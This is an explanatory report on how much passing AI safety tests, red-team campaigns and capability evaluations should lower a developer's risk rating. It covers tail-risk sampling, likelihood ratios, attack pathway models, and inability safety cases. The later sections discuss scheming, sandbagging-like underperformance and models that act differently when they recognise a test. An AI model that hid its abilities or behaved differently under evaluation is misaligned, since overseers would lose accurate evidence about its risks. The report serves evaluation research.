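*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. The study gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, an automated judge rated 1.6% of the answers harmful. Over 10,000 random samples per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

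Nobody wants to pay for 10,000 samples of every prompt, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They adjusted a copy of the model's internal activity to make it less safe, drew answers from this copy, and then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the real model was to give it. For a prompt $c$, with $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the unsafe copy, the estimated chance of harm is

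$$\hat{Q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i \mid c)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With about 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, at a tenth to a twentieth of the usual cost.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used the prompts in a test to forecast the risk from prompts nobody had tried. They measured the probability that each prompt would produce the bad behaviour, took the ten highest values and extrapolated the trend to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. About a third of the time, they underestimated how dangerous the worst prompt in a larger set would be.

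A developer using these methods could distinguish between two clean runs with the same failure count. A run in which the worst of the 520 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing harm is far more reassuring than one in which that chance is one in a thousand. But Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a request's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Both methods therefore loosen the sample-size limit only for requests similar to those tested.

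### Discrimination and positive controls

A skilled attacker who adapts to each refusal may learn more in an afternoon than a tester could from a fixed list of prompts. Kaur puts such a test on the same scale by replacing the harm rates with two probabilities for the whole procedure: $q_1$, the chance that it draws out harm if the model is dangerous, and $q_0$, the same chance if the model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of one clean attempt is $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$.

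If a red-team campaign has $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.1, one clean campaign has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. If the campaign has $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.85, it breaks nearly every model, safe or dangerous, and one clean attempt has a ratio of only 0.67. If the two probabilities are equal, a clean result provides no evidence, however skilled the attackers are. The value of a pass therefore depends on the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$, not just on a high success rate against dangerous models. Kaur's campaign figures are illustrative and don't describe any real red team.

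To learn $q_1$, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model already known to have the dangerous ability. They run the full procedure on it and count how often they succeed. For a safeguard test like the developer's, the reference might be a copy of the model with its classifier and refusal training weakened to a level the developer would call unacceptable. If the red team can't break the weakened copy, its failure to break the real one is no evidence that the real one is secure. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the dangerous ability in them.

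Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, reach a similar point from a model of capability testing. They assign a test sensitivity $r(u)$ to every level of danger $u$. If a model's true level is $y_t$ and the threshold is $y^*$, the chance that testers miss the crossing is

$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

If no tests cover the levels between the threshold and the model's true level, the integral is zero and the testers are certain to miss that the model has crossed the threshold. They would need an integral of about 2.3 to cut the chance of a miss to 10% ($q_1$ = 0.9).

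Estimating $q_1$ has the same small-sample problem as the original test. If the red team breaks the reference model in three campaigns out of three, the 95% lower limit on $q_1$ is only 37%. An error in $q_1$ matters because, with $q_0$ at 0.1, a clean campaign lowers the 10% prior to 1.2% if $q_1$ is 0.9, but only to 4.7% if $q_1$ is 0.6. $q_0$ is even harder to estimate, since testers need a model they are confident is acceptable. And if the real model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rate on the reference model overstates how often the procedure would catch a problem in the real one.

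### What counts as one trial

An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, because the messages all follow a single line of attack and may all fail for the same reason if the expert has misunderstood how the classifier works. To get a second trial, the developer has to start again with a different operator and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to abuse the method by counting each message as a separate trial.

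A fixed list of prompts has a milder form of the same problem, because writers often produce many prompts from one template. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by DEFF gives a rough effective sample size. If the developer's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, DEFF would be 3.4 and the effective sample about 153. The ratio of 0.77 would weaken to roughly 0.93, and the 10% prior would fall only to about 9.3%.

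Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how confusing the unit can be. As Kaur recounts, Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found four on which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. Counting by prompt gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so what matters to them is the rate of harmful responses, which cannot be calculated from the card.

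Independence between campaigns is also hard to achieve. Suppose each of two teams misses a dangerous model 10% of the time, and half of those misses come from a weakness that neither team knows how to look for. Two clean campaigns then give a likelihood ratio of about 0.065, compared with 0.012 if the campaigns were fully independent. Hiring more teams with the same blind spot could never bring the ratio below 0.05.

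### The developer's 10%

If the trials are independent, Kaur's formulas give the following results for the developer. The last column converts the probability of danger into a yearly chance of catastrophe, using the invented figures from earlier: 1 in 10,000 if the controls work and 1 in 100 if they don't.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is dangerous | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
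|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 520 clean prompts | 0.77 | 7.9% | 1 in 1,100 |
| One clean campaign | 0.11 | 1.2% | 1 in 4,500 |
| Two independent clean campaigns | 0.012 | 0.14% | 1 in 8,800 |

If the developer grades the probability of danger on a scale with a band edge at 1%, only clean results from the two independent campaigns lower the probability below that edge. One good campaign leaves it just above 1%, and the 520 prompts leave it far above.

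The second campaign cuts the probability of danger about ninefold but only halves the yearly chance of catastrophe, because most of what remains is the risk the developer would run even if the controls worked perfectly. No amount of testing can take the yearly chance below 1 in 10,000 unless something changes that baseline. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the two quantities separate, with a capability score as an input to a risk model and the output in units of likelihood and harm.

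The comparison also favors the campaigns. For the 520 prompts, "dangerous" meant a harm rate of 0.1% and "acceptable" meant 0.05%. A red team is unlikely to break the first model 90% of the time and the second only 10% of the time. That gap is more plausible if a dangerous model has a reliable way past its safeguards and an acceptable one doesn't. A sharper contrast would also make the prompts somewhat more informative. But even if an acceptable model never produced harm and a dangerous one did so 0.1% of the time, a clean run of 520 would have a likelihood ratio of 0.59 and would lower the 10% only to 6.2%.

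### How much evidence is enough

Releasing a dangerous model is usually far costlier than delaying a safe one. Call the first cost $C_{FN}$, for a false negative, the second $C_{FP}$, for a false positive, and their ratio $L$. Release has the lower expected cost when

$$P(H_1 \mid \text{data})\,C_{FN} \le P(H_0 \mid \text{data})\,C_{FP},$$

which means that the posterior odds of danger must be no higher than $1/L$. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds $O_0$ times the likelihood ratio, the test has to deliver a ratio of at most

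$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a delay. The regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if the harm rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

The developer starts from odds of 1 to 9, so it needs less evidence. With $L$ = 100, the required ratio is 0.09. One clean campaign, at 0.11, narrowly misses this, while two independent ones are more than enough. About 4,800 plain prompts would also be enough if the dangerous rate were 0.1%. With $L$ = 10, the required ratio is 0.9, so a clean result on the 520 prompts could already justify releasing a product whose worst failure is an expensive nuisance.

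For a mass-casualty attack, $L$ might be a million. Six fully independent campaigns would meet even that standard, because each divides the odds by nine. But this argument depends almost entirely on the campaigns being independent. If they share the blind spot described above, no number of campaigns could satisfy a loss ratio higher than 180.

The sceptic's point that underrating the risk is much worse than overrating it applies to the decision, but it is a poor reason to keep the likelihood high. The register already has a column for severity, so an assessor who refuses to lower the likelihood because the outcome would be terrible counts severity twice. A candid assessor would record 7.9% and say that it is still far too high.

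### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers faced this problem with the software that flies aircraft long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testers with one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

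The usual hope was to find bugs, fix them, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to data from six programs and found that discovering the last bug before reaching the target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. They allowed one theoretical exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If real inputs arrive once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough.

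A misuse classifier looks closer to the exception than an autopilot does, because serious attempts at a biological attack are presumably rare and a developer can replay thousands of suspicious requests in an hour. But the calculation treats each test as a random draw from the inputs the system will meet, whereas attackers choose their inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the same limit in terms of belief. They took an observer who starts out ignorant of the failure rate and watches a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for a further $t$ hours without failing is then

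$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t},$$

which is one half when $t = t_0$. By the same reasoning, an assessor who knew nothing about the model beforehand could take 520 clean prompts as grounds for an even bet that the next 520 will be clean as well.

Prior knowledge can support a stronger conclusion, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after a system had run for 1,000 hours without failure, that it had an even chance of running for a million hours. In one example that met this condition, the observer was already 46% sure that the system would last that long, so the test added 4 percentage points.

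Such a prior could come from a good record with earlier products. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an assessor who began with no opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight acceptable models in a row would give 90%, the same figure the imaginary developer started with. Littlewood and Strigini regard even this as optimistic, because the next product may differ from the earlier ones in some way that matters. They also found that a good record followed by a clean test supports more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

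Other engineers later read the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had proposed one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the available money, and faster computers had moved it by making very long simulated tests feasible. Doubt then shifted to whether the test equipment worked and whether the checker could recognise a wrong answer. A developer that expanded its test from 520 prompts to 100,000 would have the same doubt about the automated judge that reads the responses.

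The 1993 paper cites draft regulatory guidance for the British nuclear industry that barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The plant needed separate safety systems to reduce the risk further, however many tests the software passed. An AI developer could set a similar floor in its risk register, so that clean tests could lower the likelihood only to a stated level and any further reduction would require a new, independent control.

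## Which pathways a narrow test covers, and whether severity changes

A narrow test examines only some of the pathways that the hypothetical register entry covers. Suppose a pass justifies cutting the risk from the tested part to a fifth of its previous level. How far the rating for the whole entry should fall depends on how that part combines with the rest.

### Alternative pathways

Suppose attackers can cause the catastrophe by several separate pathways, and the tested one carries 30% of the total risk. A pass cuts that 30% to 6%. The other 70% stays as it was, so the total falls by only 24%. If the tested pathway carries a share $w$ of the risk and a pass cuts it to a fraction $k$ of its former size, then

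$$\frac{R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}} = 1 - w(1-k).$$

Even a perfect test, with $k = 0$, can't lower the total by more than $w$, which here is 30%.

Repeating the test would reduce the total risk even less. If a second pass again cut the risk from the same pathway to a fifth, the total would drop by only another 6%, because the untested pathways now account for 92% of the remaining risk. The developer would learn more by testing a different pathway.

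The 24% also assumes that attackers don't switch. Someone who finds the model useless for one pathway may try another, and the total then falls by less. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written for the research organisation SaferAI, distinguish two cases. At a "CHOICE" gate, an attacker has to commit to one route, for example because a failed attempt would expose them. At an "OR" gate, an attacker can try every route, and if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

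$$P = 1 - \prod_r (1 - p_r).$$

If three independent routes each work half the time, an attacker who tries them all succeeds 87.5% of the time. If a test shows that one of the routes works only 10% of the time, the figure falls to 77.5%. An 80% lower success rate on one route therefore lowers the attacker's overall success rate by only 11%.

The share $w$ depends on which outcome the entry describes. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $67.9 billion a year to the expected harm from cybercrime. About 73% of that comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware. A test of advanced intrusion therefore covers only about 27% of the total, and cutting that part by 80% would lower the total by about 22%. Anterola and colleagues chose these figures as illustrations and say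 that the split between pathways is a modelling choice. Phishing emails rarely cause a catastrophe by themselves, so in an entry limited to catastrophic attacks, advanced intrusion might account for nearly all the risk, and passing the same test would matter much more.

### A step that every attacker needs

An attack with several steps succeeds only if every step does. If $p_i$ is the chance of completing step $i$ once the earlier steps have succeeded, then

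$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k.$$

Cutting any one of these factors to a fifth cuts their product to a fifth. If every pathway needs the same step, reducing that factor to a fifth lowers the total risk by 80%, compared with 24% when only one pathway needs it. A narrow test of a step that every pathway needs can therefore be strong evidence about a broad risk.

This works only if attackers can't get past the step without the model. A capability test can show that the model doesn't help, but attackers may still complete the step by themselves. Suppose the assessor had assumed that attackers with the model would complete the step 50% of the time. If they would complete it only 10% of the time without the model, a pass cuts the risk to a fifth of its former level. If they would complete it 40% of the time without the model, a pass cuts the risk only to four fifths.

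Some of the remaining risk may not belong in the entry at all, because the entry is about the model's contribution. Murray, Barrett and colleagues call this "marginal risk", and calculate it by subtracting the risk that would exist without AI. Here is an invented attack with two steps:

| | Hard step | Easier step | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| With the model, as first assumed | 50% | 40% | 20% |
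| After a test shows no help with the hard step | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| After a test shows no help with the easier step | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The pass on the hard step cuts the overall chance from 20% to 4% and the model's contribution from 18 percentage points to 2. The same result on the easier step would lower the model's contribution only to 8 points.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to identify the attackers before choosing a test. It recommends testing abilities that are bottlenecks for those attackers, cover the hardest part of the work, or let them operate at a much larger scale. Its example is a software developer at a power plant or similar site who has no background in security. This person can already program, so testing whether the model can write ordinary code would be of little use. Testing the ability to move unnoticed between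 machines on the plant's network would be much more useful.

Steps that attackers already find easy are poor candidates too. In the SaferAI method, experts don't estimate AI's effect on a cyberattack step if attackers complete it more than 85% of the time without AI. AI could raise that rate to 100% at most, so showing that a model doesn't help with such a step could lower the total by at most 15%.

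A narrow test can easily target the wrong bottleneck. Anterola and colleagues took their step probabilities from a model of a ransomware attack, in which experts expected AI to help most with getting into the network and running malicious code. When testers ran AI models through a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, the hard parts were moving between machines and getting data out. A test designed around the ransomware attack could miss both.

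Testing the whole attack avoids guesswork, but a pass covers only attacks the model carries out alone. In the simulated network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished in ten attempts. A skilled human who could do the steps where it got stuck might still use it for the others. Mythos Preview later finished in six of ten attempts.

Several pathways can also depend on the same safeguards. The imaginary developer's refusal training and classifier apply to everyone who uses the model through its servers. If a red team that tries many kinds of attack can't get past them, the result covers all those users, whereas the 520 plain prompts cover mainly the people who ask directly. Neither result covers someone who steals the weights, since the thief can run the model without the classifier. If a quarter of the risk comes from theft, even perfect safeguards on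 the servers leave that quarter in place.

### From benchmark scores to step probabilities

To use these formulas, an assessor needs a number for each step, and a benchmark score isn't a probability that an attack will succeed. The SaferAI method has six stages for getting from one to the other:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the harm from a success.
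3. Estimate all of these for a world without AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose benchmarks that are relevant to the steps, that researchers accept, and that current models haven't nearly maxed out.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change for models of different ability.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total.

The fifth stage connects a test to a risk. Analysts rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five of them. For each one, they ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves that task, succeeding more than nine times out of ten, but can't reliably solve harder ones. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a certain type of malware. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers with each other,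 and revise them.

Suppose the experts estimate that a step has a 20% chance of success with a model that can solve the second task and a 30% chance with one that can also solve the third. If the developer had assumed that its new model would solve the third task and it doesn't, the estimate falls from 30% to 20%, and any pathway that needs the step becomes a third less likely to succeed. The score may also change the expected number of attackers and attempts, because experts estimate those for each level of ability too.

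The method can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario from experts who know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, so SaferAI also tried using language models in place of experts. In a small check of the human review, the analysts falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a benchmark based on 40 real software vulnerabilities. The best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, compared with no AI. All four kinds of estimate contributed to the increase, including the number of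 attackers and the damage per attack, and none dominated. A test that measures only whether a model makes individual attacks more likely to succeed would therefore miss part of the risk.

The benchmarks also fit some steps badly. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into handing over access), but the cyber models' estimates for such steps were still based on both. A poor score on Cybench would therefore have lowered the estimate for a phishing step that nobody had tested. The authors acknowledge this limitation and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. By July 2026 the top score on Cybench was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues ruled the benchmark out as an indicator because it could no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

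Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term, a small probability for pathways that nobody thought of, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. A developer that passed a test on every modelled pathway could then reduce the estimated risk almost to nothing, although the tests would provide very little evidence about pathways missing from the model. An assessor who uses such a model to lower a rating should restore a nonzero leak term.

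Even with these faults, the method is useful for deciding how much a pass should lower the rating, because it requires the assessor to record which step a test covers and how much of the risk depends on that step. A critic can then dispute the 30% in the earlier example directly.

### Why biology has no number yet

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a quantitative threshold. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it, and evading detection. Existing tests mostly cover planning and parts of enhancement, where the obstacle is largely a lack of knowledge, and none of the tests they list measures delivery.

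Analysts can check their estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports and other records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check against. The number of attempts each year is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a full attack, and the casualty figures are hypothetical. Experts can still refine their estimates by discussing them.

No biological test meets all three of the conditions that Anterola and colleagues set for a good indicator: current models haven't reached its maximum score, the research community has validated it, and it covers the whole attack. Anthropic's trials, in which experts work with and without its models, come closest, but outsiders can't repeat them. In a 2024 trial, the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. RAND scored whole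 plans, so its result can't provide a probability for each stage.

There is still a reasonable case for crediting a narrow biological test. Several stages of an attack require hands-on laboratory skill or physical materials, and even a large improvement in planning adds little if attackers nearly always fail later. A convincing test that a model can't help with the hardest laboratory stage would therefore be evidence about many pathways. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on this idea. It would apply when AI raised the estimated chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, such as two, and most of the increase came from acquisition, formulation and delivery. Nobody has yet produced the estimates this threshold would need.

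There are two arguments against lowering a rating because of a physical bottleneck. First, attackers may have several ways to obtain an agent and several ways to spread it, so a stage that looks like a single bottleneck may be a set of alternatives. Second, AI design tools and automated laboratories are making some of the physical stages easier. Anterola and colleagues treat the physical bottleneck as a time-limited assumption and say experts still dispute how many alternative routes exist. An assessor who lowers a rating because of this bottleneck should therefore record it as an assumption and set a date to review it.

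The imaginary developer would mostly be guessing at the share of biological risk that its test covers, but it can still use an upper bound on that share to limit what it claims. If nobody can defend a share above 30%, passing the test can't justify lowering its estimate of total biological risk by more than 30%.

### When severity may change

A pass normally changes the likelihood of the event but not the severity of its outcome. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A capability test examines the hazard, and a pass makes the event less likely. If someone released a pathogen anyway, the death toll would depend on the pathogen and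 the public-health response, and the test result wouldn't change either of them.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) has a strict version of this rule. Engineers list the ways a product can fail and score each one for severity, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. They then multiply the three scores to get a priority number. After corrective action, they may lower the scores for occurrence and detection. But according to NPTEL's *Design for Reliability and Quality*, from an Indian programme of university courses, "unless the failure mode has been eliminated, severity should not change."

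In FMEA, a new inspection that would catch a fault before the product ships can lower the detection score, regardless of any single inspection's result. By analogy, an AI developer could earn credit for having a sensitive test even when a model fails it. The register described earlier has no detection column, so people may be tempted to record the value of a good test as a lower likelihood.

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, is more permissive about severity. Engineers can reduce severity as well as probability by changing the design or adding a safety feature, and they must verify that the measure works. A smaller fuel tank, for example, can limit the size of a fire. But the standard's highest severity category starts at a single death, so cutting the possible toll from 1,000 deaths to 10 wouldn't change the category. Under both methods, a test alone doesn't justify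 lowering severity.

The first exception to the general rule is a test of a control that limits the damage. Suppose an AI agent manages $2 billion for a company, and the bank caps its payments at $10 million a day and freezes the account after the first suspicious one. If the developer rated severity without counting the cap, and a test then shows that the cap holds, the worst loss falls from $2 billion to about $10 million, and the severity level should fall with it. The cap has to hold even when the agent is trying to get around it. If the cap might fail one time in a hundred, the $2 billion loss is still possible, and the register should keep that loss as a separate row with its original severity and a lower likelihood.

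Refusal training and a misuse classifier may prevent an attack, but they don't help contain an outbreak once it has started, so the developer's entry stays at severity 5.

### Known and novel weapons

The second exception is a capability ceiling that removes the worst scenario. A model can affect both the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does if it succeeds, and experts using the SaferAI method estimate that harm separately for each level of ability. If a model can't help with the most destructive kind of attack, the worst outcome it could contribute to is less severe. This resembles the FMEA condition that the failure mode is gone, except that the developer found it was absent and didn't have to remove it.

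Biological and chemical weapons are a good example, since Anthropic's safety policy has separate thresholds for known and novel ones. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of the threshold for novel weapons, which refers to damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the yearly chance of an attack with a known weapon is 1 in 1,000, with 10,000 deaths if it happens. For a novel weapon, the chance is 1 in 100,000, with 20 million deaths. Each pass in the table cuts the chance of the tested kind of attack to a fifth:

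| | Yearly chance of either attack | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 0.101% | 210 |
| After a pass on known weapons | 0.021% | 202 |
| After a pass on novel weapons | 0.1002% | 50 |

The pass on known weapons cuts the likelihood by almost 80% but barely changes the expected deaths. The pass on novel weapons cuts expected deaths by about three quarters and barely changes the likelihood. If one row covers both kinds of weapon, the assessor might lower the rating only after the pass on known weapons, even though the pass on novel weapons removes far more expected harm.

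The severity level might not fall even if the developer ruled out novel weapons completely. An attack that killed 10,000 people would still be far above California's threshold and score 5 out of 5 on most registers. The level would fall only on a scale that separates thousands of deaths from millions.

The 520 prompts can't establish a ceiling, because the safeguards were on. A better test would target an ability that every novel weapon requires, because a very low score would suggest that the model couldn't supply it. Anterola and colleagues describe a test of designing biological sequences that Anthropic considers an early indicator of help with novel weapons, "necessary but not sufficient". Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of human participants, which doesn't show that it can help make a novel weapon but means this test can't rule that out.

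The simplest fix for the register is to give known and novel weapons separate rows. Both would probably have severity 5, but their likelihoods would differ. A pass could then lower the likelihood only in the row for the kind of weapon the test covered.

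## Whether the result holds outside the test, and doubt about the assessment itself

The calculations so far assumed that if a model gave no help with the hard step of an attack during a test, it can't help with that step. But a test shows only what the model does under the testers' conditions, and attackers may have better tools and more time. The reasoning from the result to the rating may also contain a mistake that more testing of the same kind wouldn't reveal.

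### A score is a lower bound

When a model fails a dangerous task, testers learn only that it didn't succeed with the help they gave it, whereas a success shows that it can do the task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation, but nobody has a principled way to tell when they have reached the model's limit.

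The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. Without retraining the model, a project called Naptime then gave it new scaffolding, which is software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. Its score rose to 71% with a single attempt at each flaw and to 100% with several. An assessor who had lowered a cyberattack rating because of the 5% score would have badly underestimated the model.

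Scaffolding is one of several things that can change after a test. Someone with access to the weights can fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the dangerous task. A model that can do most of a task may learn the rest from material an attacker puts in the prompt. The deployed product may also differ from the version tested, for instance by having web access or long-term memory.

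Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure to elicit a capability isn't, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. This is right about techniques invented after the test but too sweeping about those that already exist, because testers can use a positive control to measure how often their procedure finds a dangerous ability. A pass can therefore be good evidence about what people could do with the model on the test date, and weaker evidence about the same model a year later. The register entry covers the whole period of use, so a rating lowered because of a capability test should have an expiry date.

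For misuse, testers need only get more out of the model than any attacker will, even if they don't find its absolute limit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, since a developer can give its testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version that never refuses and permission to fine-tune it. Testers can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state with its own specialists, and theft of the weights would remove most of the testers' advantage. A pass could therefore support a lower likelihood rating for misuse by lone amateurs without changing the rating for state programmes.

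Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is less demanding. It notes that testers can always improve a model's performance somehow, so elicitation has no natural stopping point. The paper considers it probably too cautious, and a poor use of resources, to require more effort than an attacker is likely to make, but it doesn't say how much effort is enough. This position is reasonable for deciding where to spend a safety budget, but it is a weak basis for lowering a severity-5 entry, because a tester who tries less hard than the attacker hasn't tested what the attacker can do.

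Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is harder for models that might cause harm on their own initiative, because testers can't use a human attacker's skill as the standard and the model might use abilities that testers failed to draw out.

### Inability arguments and their margins

The best reply to the lower-bound problem is that some models are so far from dangerous that imperfect elicitation hardly matters. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, claiming that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. After a red team has listed the ways someone might use the system to cause a catastrophe, the developer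 has to defend five claims:

- The red team has designed "proxy tasks", safe substitutes for the dangerous work, that a system must be able to do before it could carry out any strategy on the list.
- The system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities.
- The system will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
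- The red team is good enough, compared with real attackers and with the system itself, at finding ways to cause harm.

A test result by itself supports only the second claim. The others need separate evidence, and the last is especially hard to defend because a red team will always miss something.

The developer can make up for this by demonstrating a margin of safety. Testers give the system easier versions of the dangerous task, or parts of it, and find the hardest one it can manage. If it fails even at tasks far easier than a real attack, better scaffolding is unlikely to make it capable of the attack. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2, an early and weak language model, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They think capability evaluations could be strong enough to establish acceptable risk with no other argument, provided the margin is large.

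A yes-or-no test doesn't show how close a model came to succeeding. A model that completes none of ten full attacks might have failed at the first step each time or at the last. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* therefore favors evaluations that record gradual progress, for instance through milestones within a task.

Developers also use margins to cover the time between tests. They set a "safety buffer" in months or in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and choose a pass mark that a model should exceed well before it reaches the capability threshold. Here is an invented case. The threshold is at 100 points, the new model scores 40, better scaffolding could add 30, and the developer's models improve by 5 points a month. The pass then covers new models for

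$$\frac{100 - 40 - 30}{5} = 6 \text{ months}.$$

The same calculation gives one month for a later model that scores 65 and zero months for one that scores 70. The model that scores 70 is still 30 points below the threshold, so it would pass any test that only checks whether it has crossed it.

The inputs to this sum are also the hardest things to know. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways a buffer can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than expected, so that models cross it between two tests. A single advance may produce both the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time. Abilities may also develop in a different order than the testers assumed, so that a model becomes dangerous without ever showing the warning sign. A jump like the one from 5% to 71% would use up most buffers in a day.

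A large margin below the threshold is a good reason to credit a capability pass, and a smaller margin should earn less credit. Clymer and colleagues rate the scalability of inability arguments as weak, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. According to Google DeepMind's paper, inability arguments are no longer sufficient once a model reaches the threshold, and the developer needs safeguards. In the register, the developer then has to keep the inherent likelihood high and base any case for lower risk on the controls.

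Inability arguments are already hard to sustain for recent models. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asking whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model didn't reliably show these abilities on the tests, but weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

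A likelihood ratio would answer their question, but they chose not to report numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The main disputes were also about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use, and precise arithmetic on the scores wouldn't have settled either one.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

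Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition is harmless unless it changes how the model behaves, in which case the test no longer measures what users will see.

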